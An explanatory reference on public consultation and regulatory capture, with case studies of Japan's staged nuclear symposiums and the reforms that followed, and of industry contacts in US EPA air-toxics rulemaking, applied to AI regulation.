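# How AI regulators can consult the public independently of the firms they oversee

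## Public consultation and regulatory capture: the basic ideas

A regulator is a public body that sets rules for an industry, or enforces rules that a legislature has set, and can usually license, inspect or fine the companies in it. Examples include nuclear safety agencies, drug agencies and utility commissions. Most regulators also ask people outside government for their views before or after a decision. The companies they oversee take part in these consultations, as do those companies' trade associations and consultants. Here, "regulated firm" refers to all three. Regulated firms tend to have more money, staff and knowledge of the subject than anyone else who responds.

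Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. People often propose public consultation as a remedy, but consultation can itself contribute to capture if a firm gains control of it and passes off its own preferences as the public's.

### How regulators consult

The written comment is the most formal of the four common forms of consultation. Under the US procedure of notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone who sends one, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Courts expect it to answer the significant ones. Comments are a good way to supply data, raise legal objections and point out drafting errors. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency valued comments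 with data and technical recommendations.

However, an agency that must respond to comments does not have to agree with them. Tran and colleagues also describe an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. One interpretation in that analysis is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will survive in court. The duty to respond also covers only proposed rules. When an agency issues a request for information, as US agencies have often done on AI, it does not have to respond to the replies.

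Public meetings let residents question officials face to face, raise local facts and show how strongly they feel. They are a poor measure of public opinion because the result depends on who attends. The law often requires a regulator to hold a meeting and keep a record of it, but much less often requires it to answer each speaker.

Advisory bodies are committees of outside experts or interest groups, usually appointed by the regulator. They can work on a technical problem for months or years, longer than any comment period allows. The regulator normally doesn't have to follow their advice.

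A citizen panel is a group of residents chosen by lottery to match the population in age, education and similar traits. The members hear briefings, question experts and write recommendations. A panel can provide the considered view of people with no stake in the industry, which is hard to get any other way. The regulator may ignore the recommendations unless a statute says otherwise or the organisers promised a reply in advance. So of the four methods, only written comments on a proposed rule reliably oblige a US regulator by law to respond.

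### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Stigler listed four things firms want from the state's power to coerce: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. Firms often get them because each firm has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses only a little. According to the economics publication ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew this reasoning from Mancur Olson's work on collective action, concluding that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a scattered public.

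One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that every US state set for trucks in the early 1930s. The railways were losing freight to trucks, so they had an interest in low limits. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railways carried freight over longer distances (and so had less to fear from trucks), and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one, a difference that is hard to explain as a way to protect the road surface.

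Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture." People still came to associate the article with that phrase, and with the habit of concluding that those who gain from a rule bought it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this habit has produced a great many false diagnoses. Any rule will leave somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds. On their definition, capture occurs when regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Someone who alleges it has to do three things:

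- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring the move about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This is a demanding test. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, only comes close to passing the test. In Stigler's account, the board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. Carpenter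 and Moss regard it as perhaps the best American case of capture, but still find too little evidence of deliberate industry action.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet, since people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests one workable standard, which is the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. An agency's drift from its statute toward what the industry wants is at least something definite to measure.

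Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when firms have reduced the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than without it, and strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the policy. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Stigler worried about rules that shut out competitors, and Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. Most of the recent concern about capture, in AI and in other fields, is about the corrosive kind.

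### Pressure, information and shared outlook

Some capture works by pressure. A company gives money to politicians who control the agency's budget, threatens to sue, or hints to an official that a well-paid job is waiting. The official may know what the public interest requires and still give way. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, would classify the cruder forms of pressure, such as bribes, threats to block a reappointment and promises of a later job, as corruption rather than capture. Carpenter and Moss define capture by its result, so their definition includes any mechanism that produces it. This broader definition suits the study of consultations better, because payment, private contact and persuasion tend to occur together in them.

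Capture can also work through what a regulator knows and takes for granted. An official who has heard only the industry's account of the facts, or who has spent years among its engineers and come to see problems as they do, may serve the firms without noticing. James Kwak, in his chapter in the Carpenter and Moss volume, calls the second of these cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard of proof to it, counting a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms deliberately worked to produce it and it harmed the public. Disclosure rules can expose a donation or a private meeting, but they do much less about a one-sided education. A well-run consultation has most to offer here because it can give the regulator facts from other people.

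Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for these mechanisms in US policy on general-purpose AI. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, with experts from government, research and civil society. They approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Three of their mechanisms concern information.

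*Agenda-setting* means steering what policymakers talk about, and in what terms. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than anything else. A company can host a workshop on which harms matter most, or publish a voluntary safety policy that then becomes the template for regulation. It can also turn a political question into a debate over technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing about military statistics with the military, which knows more of them and can always make new ones.

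*Information management* means withholding facts or releasing only the flattering ones. It came up in nine interviews. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Others mentioned secrecy about training data or slow answers to official inquiries.

*Information overload* means sending officials more material than they can assess. Only one expert mentioned it, citing the many industry comments on a federal AI risk framework as a possible mild case.

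These counts record which mechanisms experts thought important when Wei and colleagues showed them a list, but they don't measure influence. Overload may have scored low partly because nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there were few formal proceedings to flood. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured. Most worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three talked about firms using regulation against competitors. They named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve, which suggests that Carpenter and Moss's first condition is hard to satisfy in this field.

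Firms' written comments look rather different from what a theory of overload would predict. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments in 40 federal proceedings on AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments *alone* let industry capture regulators through information. That seems right within limits, but citation counts don't measure influence, and a company that practises information management would also cite very little. Trade associations, which mostly speak for firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so the firms may leave that work to them. The sample also leans toward organised commenters, because the researchers dropped more than 10,000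 very short submissions, about four-fifths of them from individuals.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest catalogue of tactics, with 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers marked each mechanism they found in 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They counted 249 instances, most often in the groups for public debate and evasion of law. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

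The list of mechanisms is useful, but the frequencies are less so because they depend heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected themselves and in 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article independently, and before they discussed their answers, they agreed exactly on 21 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35. Birhane and colleagues say that they describe mechanisms and do not measure how much capture occurs. Some of what they count would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test at the outset. For example, a company that breaks a privacy law has not captured the regulator unless the regulator lets it off at the company's urging.

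### Why regulators still need to hear from firms

Shutting the firms out would be a mistake, because they hold most of the technical facts. A regulator that has never heard from the people who run a reactor or train a model will write rules that miss the danger or cannot work. For this reason, Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. The same former staffer recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who had once worked on cybercrime for the government, and who gave Congress real expertise mixed with points that suited their employer. Officials need that expertise, but they also have to be able to recognise the points that serve the firm.

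*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that strengthen the tendency toward capture: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources. AI meets all three. So the sensible aim is for regulators to take evidence from firms, check it against other sources, and keep firms from controlling how everyone else is heard.

### Independence from firms and from the government

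A regulator can be independent of the firms it oversees without being independent of the government of the day, and vice versa. Ministers can hold a consultation to legitimize a decision they have already made, with no company involved. They can also press an agency to do what an industry wants when the agency would have resisted the industry alone. Clive Briault, a former UK regulator, put "political dominance" beside regulatory capture in the title of his chapter in *Making Good Financial Regulation*, as a rival explanation of what goes wrong in regulation.

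A regulator should not necessarily be as independent of politicians as possible. Carpenter and Moss observe that when rules weaken inside an agency, the cause in many cases is the agency's greater independence from the legislature. They mention two US banking regulators that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruled without voters' approval that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and savings institutions they supervised. Independence from elected officials helps only if some influence other than the industry's replaces theirs.

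Most of the bodies that oversee frontier AI in late 2026 are closely tied to governments. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability; New York's law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training.) The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents under a state law that the attorney general enforces, and New York's DIGIT office is preparing for a law that takes effect in January 2027. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test models, largely by agreement with developers, and are not regulators in the full sense.

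### The independence checklist

Asking the same questions about each consultation makes it easier to compare ones as different as a town-hall meeting on a reactor and an online docket with millions of comments. The eight questions below were written for this reference, and no regulator has adopted them as a standard. A bad answer to one of them is a reason to examine a consultation more closely, but it does not prove capture.

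1. **Who sets the question?** People who are asked only how to build a plant cannot answer that they do not want one.
2. **Who pays for it?** Organisers who depend on a firm's money have a reason to avoid results it would dislike.
3. **Who meets the regulator beforehand?** Once officials have settled a draft with the industry, later comments rarely move it far.
4. **Who takes part?** Firms can fill seats and dockets with employees, clients and paid supporters.
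5. **Who supplies the facts?** Even careful participants will go wrong if they have heard only one side's evidence.
6. **Who runs the meeting?** The chair decides who speaks, for how long, and which questions get an answer.
7. **Who writes the record?** Officials who were not in the room will rely on the summary.
8. **Who must answer the result?** If nobody has a duty to reply, the regulator can drop an unwelcome result without giving a reason.

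## Japan's nuclear safety agency: public meetings filled with power company staff

Until 2012, Japan's main nuclear safety regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, as The Japan Times pointed out in August 2011. Another part of the ministry, the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (the "energy agency"), handled the promotion. From 2005 to 2007, the two agencies jointly held public symposiums near the Genkai, Ikata and Hamaoka nuclear plants. Each plant's owner wanted to run a reactor on mixed-oxide fuel, which combines uranium with plutonium recovered from spent fuel.

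No law required these symposiums. In all three cases the minister had licensed the new fuel before residents met (at Genkai, less than a month before), so residents could no longer affect the national decision. But Japanese utilities sign safety agreements with the prefecture and town around a plant, and often need their consent before altering a reactor. In these cases the utilities still needed that consent, and both they and officials saw a successful symposium as an important step towards getting it.

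### What officials asked the utilities to do

Most of what we know comes from the *Final Report* (2011) of the Third-Party Investigation Committee on Nuclear Power Symposiums, an independent panel that the ministry appointed that year. Utility staff routinely visited NISA to plan symposiums and take instructions. During planning for the Genkai symposium in 2005, the head of NISA's public relations division for nuclear safety told Kyushu Electric that its people should attend in large numbers and speak. The division head wanted to avoid empty seats and a question session in which only opponents spoke. Kyushu Electric's representative recorded this as a request to mobilise people and plant questions. The company had meant to call on its staff anyway. Of the 626 people who attended, 96 were its employees or associates.

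Shikoku Electric got the same message before the Ikata symposium in 2006, and was also told that speakers could read from a sheet and that the company could prepare notes for them. According to the company's memo, NISA thought the event's success depended on getting a crowd, having supporters speak well, and containing the opponents' shouting. Shikoku Electric gave 29 people a sheet of sample questions and opinions. Fifteen people spoke from the floor, ten of them at the company's request.

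In October 2006, NISA held three meetings on earthquake safety near Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant. To choose speakers fairly, the organisers had divided the hall into blocks of seats and planned to take questions evenly from each. The division head asked Tohoku Electric to put some of its people in every block so that support would come from all over the hall. One company memo set a target of 100 supporters for each 200-seat venue, though the panel could not establish how many came.

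Chubu Electric did only part of what NISA wanted. Before the 2007 Hamaoka symposium, a NISA official asked the company to fill seats and write questions for participants. Chubu registered about 190 of its own employees and 50 from affiliates for the symposium, which drew 524 people. It also began drafting questions, but stopped after someone at the company objected that staging was absolutely unacceptable. Instead, it asked about ten residents it knew to say honestly what they thought. The NISA official was displeased when Chubu reported this, but did not repeat the request. The refusal doesn't seem to have hurt the company's plan, since the four local cities and the governor accepted it the following February.

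### The messages of June 2011

A later, cruder episode brought these arrangements to light. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and reactors elsewhere in Japan stayed shut after routine maintenance. On 26 June the economy ministry broadcast a live programme on cable television and the internet to explain the emergency safety measures at the Genkai plant in Saga prefecture. Viewers in the prefecture could send in questions and opinions.

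Kyushu Electric wanted to restart its reactors. Four days before the broadcast, a manager in its nuclear division emailed colleagues and contractors asking for messages in favour of a restart. The company's Saga branch took sample texts to business clients. By the company's internal count, 141 people sent supportive messages: 45 employees, 17 people at contractors, 75 at client companies and four customers. The outside inquiry it later commissioned reported these figures (Kyushu Electric's Third-Party Committee, 2011).

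The committee traced the request to a meeting on 21 June between three company executives and the governor of Saga. According to one executive's note, the governor asked for opinions in favour of a restart to be sent to the programme online. The governor said the note distorted what he had meant. The committee thought the note was essentially accurate, partly because he had told the company's chairman that he couldn't remember the details.

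It also found that much the same thing had happened in 2005. Most of the questioners at the October symposium on mixed-oxide fuel had been sceptical, and the governor said publicly that the prefecture's own debate in December needed discussion from both sides. Kyushu Electric then planted seven of the eight questioners who spoke in favour at the debate, and about 655 of the 1,000 people who applied to attend had ties to the company. One of the planted questioners, an employee, said he had never heard of rice or vegetables grown around his home going unsold because of radiation, and listeners could easily have taken him for a farmer. Two days after the debate, the governor said on the radio that he had found the case for safety persuasive. The prefecture gave its consent in March 2006.

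The governor cited the debate when he explained his position, which makes this the clearest link in the affair between a staged consultation and an official decision. But the planted questions may not have deceived him. The committee concluded that prefectural officials knew about them in advance, and doubted that the governor could have sat through the debate without noticing.

### The 2011 panel and its findings

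Utilities were poor investigators of their own conduct. In late July 2011, the ministry asked them to report on past meetings. *Japan watchdog tried to plant views at nuclear forum*, published by Eco-Business, reported that Chubu had disclosed NISA's request to plant views, while five other companies, including Shikoku Electric, had found no evidence that they had tried to plant opinions. At Kyushu Electric, a senior manager ordered the disposal of files on the mixed-oxide campaign after the outside inquiry had begun. The company's committee recovered the files, some torn to pieces, and they included a seating plan for the planted questioners.

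The minister set up the independent panel on 5 August. Its four members all came from the legal profession, and its chair was Takashi Oizumi, a former head of the Osaka High Public Prosecutor's Office. The panel had to establish what part the state had played in government-sponsored meetings on nuclear power, and to recommend safeguards. It had less than two months to examine 41 events. With help from five more lawyers, it conducted 148 interviews, sent questionnaires to 186 current and former officials (all of whom answered), and went through emails on officials' work computers.

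It held that the government may advertise a meeting as widely as it likes, including through local groups, but should not separately ask a utility to bring people over whom the utility has influence, because the government is supposed to be a neutral host. It considered such a request likely to be improper even if the company ignored it. By this standard, officials had acted improperly at Genkai, Ikata, Onagawa and Hamaoka, and again in 2008 at Tomari, where the energy agency asked Hokkaido Electric to line up speakers in favour.

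The panel cleared the state over the June 2011 broadcast. An energy agency official had described the programme to two Kyushu Electric employees on 23 June, and they took the briefing as a hint to send in messages supporting a restart. But the official had not asked for any, and the company had sent its emails the day before. The employees' reaction suggests that, by then, an official could prompt such support without asking for it.

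No evidence emerged that senior officials had ordered the requests or knew about them. The panel blamed a concern with appearances, the lack of a written rule, and managers who did not know what their staff were doing. It also described a mutual dependence in which officials assumed that utilities would do as they asked, and utilities sometimes guessed what officials wanted without being told.

The ministry replied within days with its *Response to the Improper Conduct of Nuclear Power Symposiums* (2011), which banned officials from asking utilities to supply participants or opinions and promised a code of conduct and an advisory board of communication specialists. Two officials received formal reprimands and four received lesser warnings. These penalties were mild, and the stated grounds covered only Hamaoka and Tomari.

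### Whether this was capture

NISA told companies to send their staff to the symposiums, and one company partly refused, whereas in most accounts of capture a company puts pressure on the regulator. NISA's officials used the utilities to carry out their ministry's policy. That looks more like a lack of independence from the government than from the firms, although the firms benefited and had mostly planned to mobilise their staff anyway. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the symposiums show that the consultation was biased towards the industry's interest, but not that the industry caused the bias.

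In the digest of its 2012 report, the National Diet's commission on the Fukushima accident traced "regulatory capture" to decades in which politicians, officials and business pursued nuclear power as a shared national goal. It also pointed to almost fifty years of rule by one party, and to careers in which people rose by seniority and protected their own organisation. Officials knew how safety thinking was changing abroad but put off acting on it. Keeping NISA's staff away from the utilities would not have been enough while the ministry above them was still promoting nuclear power.

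### What the new regulator must disclose

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA on 19 September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners, who are supported by a secretariat of about 1,000 people. The secretariat's introductory slides, *What Are the Nuclear Regulation Authority and Its Inspections?* (2024), show that the reform took safety regulation out of the economy ministry and other departments and attached it to the environment ministry. Article 25 of the Authority's founding act requires it to guarantee "the public's right to know" by disclosing the information it holds, according to the English text in its *Communication with Stakeholders* (2019).

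On its first day the Authority adopted a transparency policy. The original text (2012) commits it to publishing documents without waiting for a request, opening meetings on the content of regulation, and recording and, in principle, disclosing its discussions with regulated companies about regulation. Under the staff rules, as amended by the Authority in 2021, a company needs an appointment to meet officials, and the Authority publishes a log of bookings and meetings. At least two officials must attend any discussion of regulation, except in an emergency, and they must publish what it covered.

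Some contacts are exempt:

- Information that Japan's disclosure law protects stays confidential.
- Internal meetings about scheduling or routine status reports need not be open.
- Officials need not publish the content of courtesy calls. If the talk turns to regulation, they must either arrange a proper meeting or disclose the conversation.
- Safety researchers on the staff, other than their directors, need not write up exchanges at academic conferences. The Authority's explanation for this 2021 change was that the paperwork discouraged discussions it wanted its researchers to have.

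The last exemption seems reasonable to me only because it is narrow. Conferences are open to researchers generally, and a private meeting with a company's engineers would not qualify.

### How the rules have held up

The Authority's rules on meetings with regulated companies failed within five months. An official had repeatedly met one company alone, in meetings booked as talks about procedure, such as how the discussion should proceed and whether the company could put its case. The meetings ran long and moved on to substance, and the company eventually received a draft of an expert group's assessment before the public did. In its *Review of the Rules on Meetings with Operators* (2013), the Authority admitted that nobody had settled whether talks about procedure counted as talks about regulation. It decided that they did, and it required two officials at every meeting with a company and disclosure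 of any meeting longer than five minutes, whatever its subject.

The 2012 policy had a larger gap, which lasted ten years. When parliament created the Authority, it passed a resolution calling for rules on contact with both companies and organisations that promote nuclear power, but the policy covered only companies. Officials could therefore meet the energy agency, NISA's old partner in the symposiums, without publishing anything.

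In 2022 the nuclear regulator's secretariat met with the energy agency about how long old reactors may run, a politically sensitive question. Officially, the secretariat began its work on 5 October, after the energy agency had openly presented its plans to the commissioners. In December, Hajime Matsukubo used a whistleblower's documents to argue in *Analysis of the Secretariat's Advance Study of Extending Reactor Lifetimes* (2022) that the work had started earlier. Matsukubo belongs to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power, but there is some confirmation from the regulator itself. The secretariat's paper amending the transparency policy (2023) cites its meetings with the energy agency on ageing reactors as the reason for changing the rules.

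Since 25 January 2023 the Authority has had to publish the date, participants, summary and documents of meetings with ministries that promote nuclear power, as it does for meetings with companies. The public learned of the 2022 meetings from a leak. Those meetings had broken no written disclosure rule, and they don't prove that the energy agency weakened any safety standard. The new definition of a meeting may still leave a gap, because it covers discussions held "in a meeting room or the like", which, read literally, excludes telephone calls.

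The routine disclosure appears to work. The Authority's log, *Meetings with Regulated Parties*, lists a two-hour discussion on 3 February 2025 about removing melted fuel from Fukushima Daiichi, with the names of those present. It also lists a three-minute courtesy call on 31 March. This much detail makes it harder for officials to pass off a long meeting as a courtesy call, but the log won't show a meeting they leave out.

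Although the meetings were disclosed, utilities could discuss a rule changed in 2026 with the regulator years before the public had a draft to comment on. The rule requires reactor operators to add back-up facilities for severe accidents, and a third on-site power supply, within a fixed period. A secretariat paper of 3 June 2026 on revising the reactor standards proposed giving operators more time by starting that period when the main plant passes its final check before use, instead of when the regulator approves its design and construction plan. The commissioners had accepted the substance on 1 April, and the June paper asked them to approve the wording and put it out for public comment. Utilities had discussed the deadline for these facilities with commissioners as early as January 2019, according to the Authority's own list of meetings.

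The Authority's rules mainly correct failures on the third question of the independence checklist (who meets the regulator beforehand) and the seventh (who writes the record). NISA failed the third because it planned its symposiums privately with the companies whose projects were under discussion. Moving regulation out of the economy ministry also helped with the sixth, because the regulator no longer shares a stage with colleagues who promote nuclear power.

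NISA failed most obviously on the fourth question, who takes part, and contact rules do little to fix that. The economy ministry's 2011 ban stops its officials from asking for a friendly audience, but a utility can still call on its own staff to attend. The ministry promised only to tell companies to stop if they did so improperly. Japan's answers to the first and eighth questions also remain weak. At Genkai, residents met after the minister had licensed the fuel, and nobody had a legal duty to answer them. In January and February 2019, the new Authority's staff held six sessions for residents near the Tokai Daini plant to explain the results of a safety review that the Authority had already finished.

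## US air pollution rules: industry meetings before the public is asked

American firms can also discuss a rule with the regulator for years before the public sees a draft. Some of the best measurements of these discussions are for the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) rules limiting toxic air pollutants. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) covers 90 of these rules, issued from 1994 to 2009, which is nearly all of them.

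Each rule covers one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Section 112 of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set a numerical limit based on how well the industry's cleanest plants control their emissions. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%. The researchers chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts, job offers and cosy relationships, so if industry dominated even there, the procedure was a more likely cause than weak officials.

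### What the EPA's records show

Most of the data came from the EPA's docket indexes and the introductions to its final rules. A docket index lists the letters, calls, meetings and comments on a rule, and law students sorted these entries by date and by who had made contact. In the introduction to each final rule, the EPA summarises the significant comments and explains what it changed in response. The students marked each change as weakening or strengthening the rule.

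Before proposing a rule, the EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. It had another 86 exchanges with industry through formal requests for information. (The article says industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public interest groups, but these averages imply about 120.) The EPA did not have to log contacts at this stage, so the true numbers are probably higher. Former employees suggested that officials were no more likely to log contacts with one group than with another, so the ratio may be about right.

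The gap between industry and public interest groups narrowed once the EPA asked for comments, but it was still wide. Industry sent an average of 35 comments on each rule, 81% of the total, while public interest groups sent an average of 2.4. Public interest groups commented on 48% of the rules, and industry commented on all of them.

The EPA then made about 13 significant changes to the average proposal, and 83% of them weakened it. Officials turned down about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of those to strengthen one. The number of weakening changes also rose with the number of industry comments (a correlation of 0.56).

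Bargaining could continue after a rule was final. The EPA later revised 70% of the rules at least once, usually without asking for comments. A firm can also sue and then negotiate a settlement in private. Wagner and colleagues cite Cary Coglianese's research on an EPA rule for wood preserving. The rule drew comments from 267 people and groups, but only three of them went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund were not among the three, and the litigation undercut positions the two groups had won earlier.

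Public interest groups did much to get the rules written. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, and the researchers think environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines. By rushing the agency, these suits may have had the perverse effect of making it depend even more on the firms' data.

### Why early contact matters

The EPA can't set an emissions limit for coke ovens without knowing how they work, which controls exist and what they cost. Firms hold most of this information, so officials ask them for it. The EPA initiated more than a third of the informal written contacts with industry. Some firms do much more than answer questions. One corporate official told Coglianese about spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation. The company submitted it, with technical data, before the EPA had really begun its own work. A draft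 like that can determine which data the agency starts from and which options it considers realistic.

The EPA has usually worked on a rule for almost four years by the time it publishes a proposal. Courts then expect the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of that proposal, so if the agency wants to make a major change, it may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Officials therefore try to get the rule right before they propose it, and afterwards they prefer changes that keep its design. Deleting a requirement is safer than adding one because nobody can complain that a deletion took them by surprise, which helps those who want a weaker rule.

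Everyone else typically has 60 to 90 days to understand a long technical document whose assumptions the firms may already know. Suppose the proposal is based on fitting filters, but an environmental group thinks the industry should switch to a cleaner raw material instead. The group is then asking for the kind of change the EPA is least willing to make. If it doesn't comment in enough detail, it also loses the right to challenge the rule in court, so the agency has less reason to worry about its views. In terms of the independence checklist, the firms that meet the regulator beforehand also get a large say in what the question is and which facts people use to answer it.

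### Business influence at other agencies

The EPA seldom names the people behind a comment it has accepted, so Wagner and colleagues had to assume that industry had asked for the changes that weakened the rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters had asked for with how each final rule differed from the proposal. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments.

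In Wagner and colleagues' sample of ten low-profile rules from each of four agencies, businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%. The bias therefore extends beyond the EPA, though it may be weaker in rules that attract more attention.

### Reasons for caution

A count of meetings doesn't measure influence. Eighty-four contacts could mean that the EPA heard the same objection many times and rejected it. Wagner and colleagues could not tell important changes from trivial ones, or know what the agency would have proposed if it had never spoken to industry. Their coding of changes that favoured public interest groups was also unreliable, scoring 0.36 when they wanted at least 0.75, so the figure of two strengthening changes per rule is rough.

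Business comments may also have succeeded because they contained better evidence. If a firm shows that the EPA has misread its test results, the agency ought to correct the limit, and the correction may count as weakening the rule. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, cites research in which form letters had less effect than sophisticated comments. Tran and colleagues found that businesses commenting on AI cited relatively few sources, but a citation count would miss the most important data for a pollution rule, the performance of the firms' own plants.

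The court record is stronger evidence. Courts ruled on challenges to six of the air toxics rules, and environmental groups won five of those cases. For example, the EPA had repeatedly refused to limit a pollutant if most plants in the industry had not already found ways to control it. These rulings come close to documenting the kind of drift from a statute that Carpenter proposed to measure. They don't prove that the firms' early meetings caused the drift, and the six rules may not represent the other 84, since someone thought these six were worth litigating to a judgment.

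Later research is mixed. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 draft rules under review by the president's budget office. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, and public interest groups had no such effect. However, Maraam Dwidar, featured in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies respond to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that policy historians often credit advocacy groups with major changes, even though business groups far outnumber them. That finding concerns national policy in general and may not apply to technical rules.

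Public attention may explain some of the disagreement. Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) found that, across forty rules, attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups. The 90 air toxics rules received very little attention. Members of Congress contacted the EPA about them 46 times in total, and major newspapers covered only 12 of them. Business influence is probably strongest over rules like these, which are technical, expensive for a few firms and unknown to almost everyone else.

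### Contact logs, early dockets and negotiated rules

US agencies generally don't have to record private contacts in the public file if they occur before a proposal is published, which is when contact logs would be most useful. In a 1977 case about the Federal Communications Commission, a federal appeals court said that officials should avoid private contacts after publishing a proposal, and put any that occur in the public file. Utility commissions often face tighter limits when they decide individual cases. Wagner and colleagues suggest requiring agencies to record contacts with interest groups both before a proposal and after a final rule, which they expect would cost little.

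The EPA's voluntary logs made the study possible but did not prevent the imbalance. A log can help outsiders affect a rule only if they see it while officials are still drafting. It also needs to show what a firm said, as Japan's nuclear regulator now requires for its meetings, because outsiders cannot rebut a firm's arguments from a list of names and dates.

An agency can go further and open a public docket containing its questions and the data it has so far, before it drafts anything. This would deal with the timing problem, but probably not with public interest groups' shortage of money and expertise. These groups took no part in more than half of the air toxics rules, even after the EPA published a proposal and invited comments, so an earlier invitation might not have brought in many more.

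State regulators may be a more practical counterweight to industry. Some gave the EPA the permits they had issued to plants, which were a non-industry source of evidence about pollution controls. When states took a clear position in their comments, they mostly wanted stronger rules, although they disagreed with one another on most rules.

Negotiated rulemaking moves the early bargaining into a formal committee. The agency gives seats to firms, public interest groups, state officials and others with a stake in the rule, and they try to agree on a text before the agency proposes it and opens the usual comment period. Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein compared this with conventional rulemaking and found that participants reported learning more, thought the rules were better and were more satisfied, but had about the same influence on the agency. Balanced seats therefore seem to improve the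 discussion more than they shift power. Each seat also needs someone with the time and knowledge to use it, and a group that lacks the resources to comment on half the rules could not take part in months of negotiation on all of them.

### Rules without comment in 2025 and 2026

All these remedies assume that the agency will eventually consult the public. US law lets it skip consultation for "good cause", meaning that consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Other exceptions cover grants, benefits, internal procedure and foreign affairs.

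Agencies relied on good cause long before the present administration. Some issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed, which dated from January 2013 to January 2025 and peaked during the pandemic. In 2012 GAO found that agencies often took comments after issuing such rules and frequently amended them. But many interim rules stay in place. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim rules published since the early 1990s.

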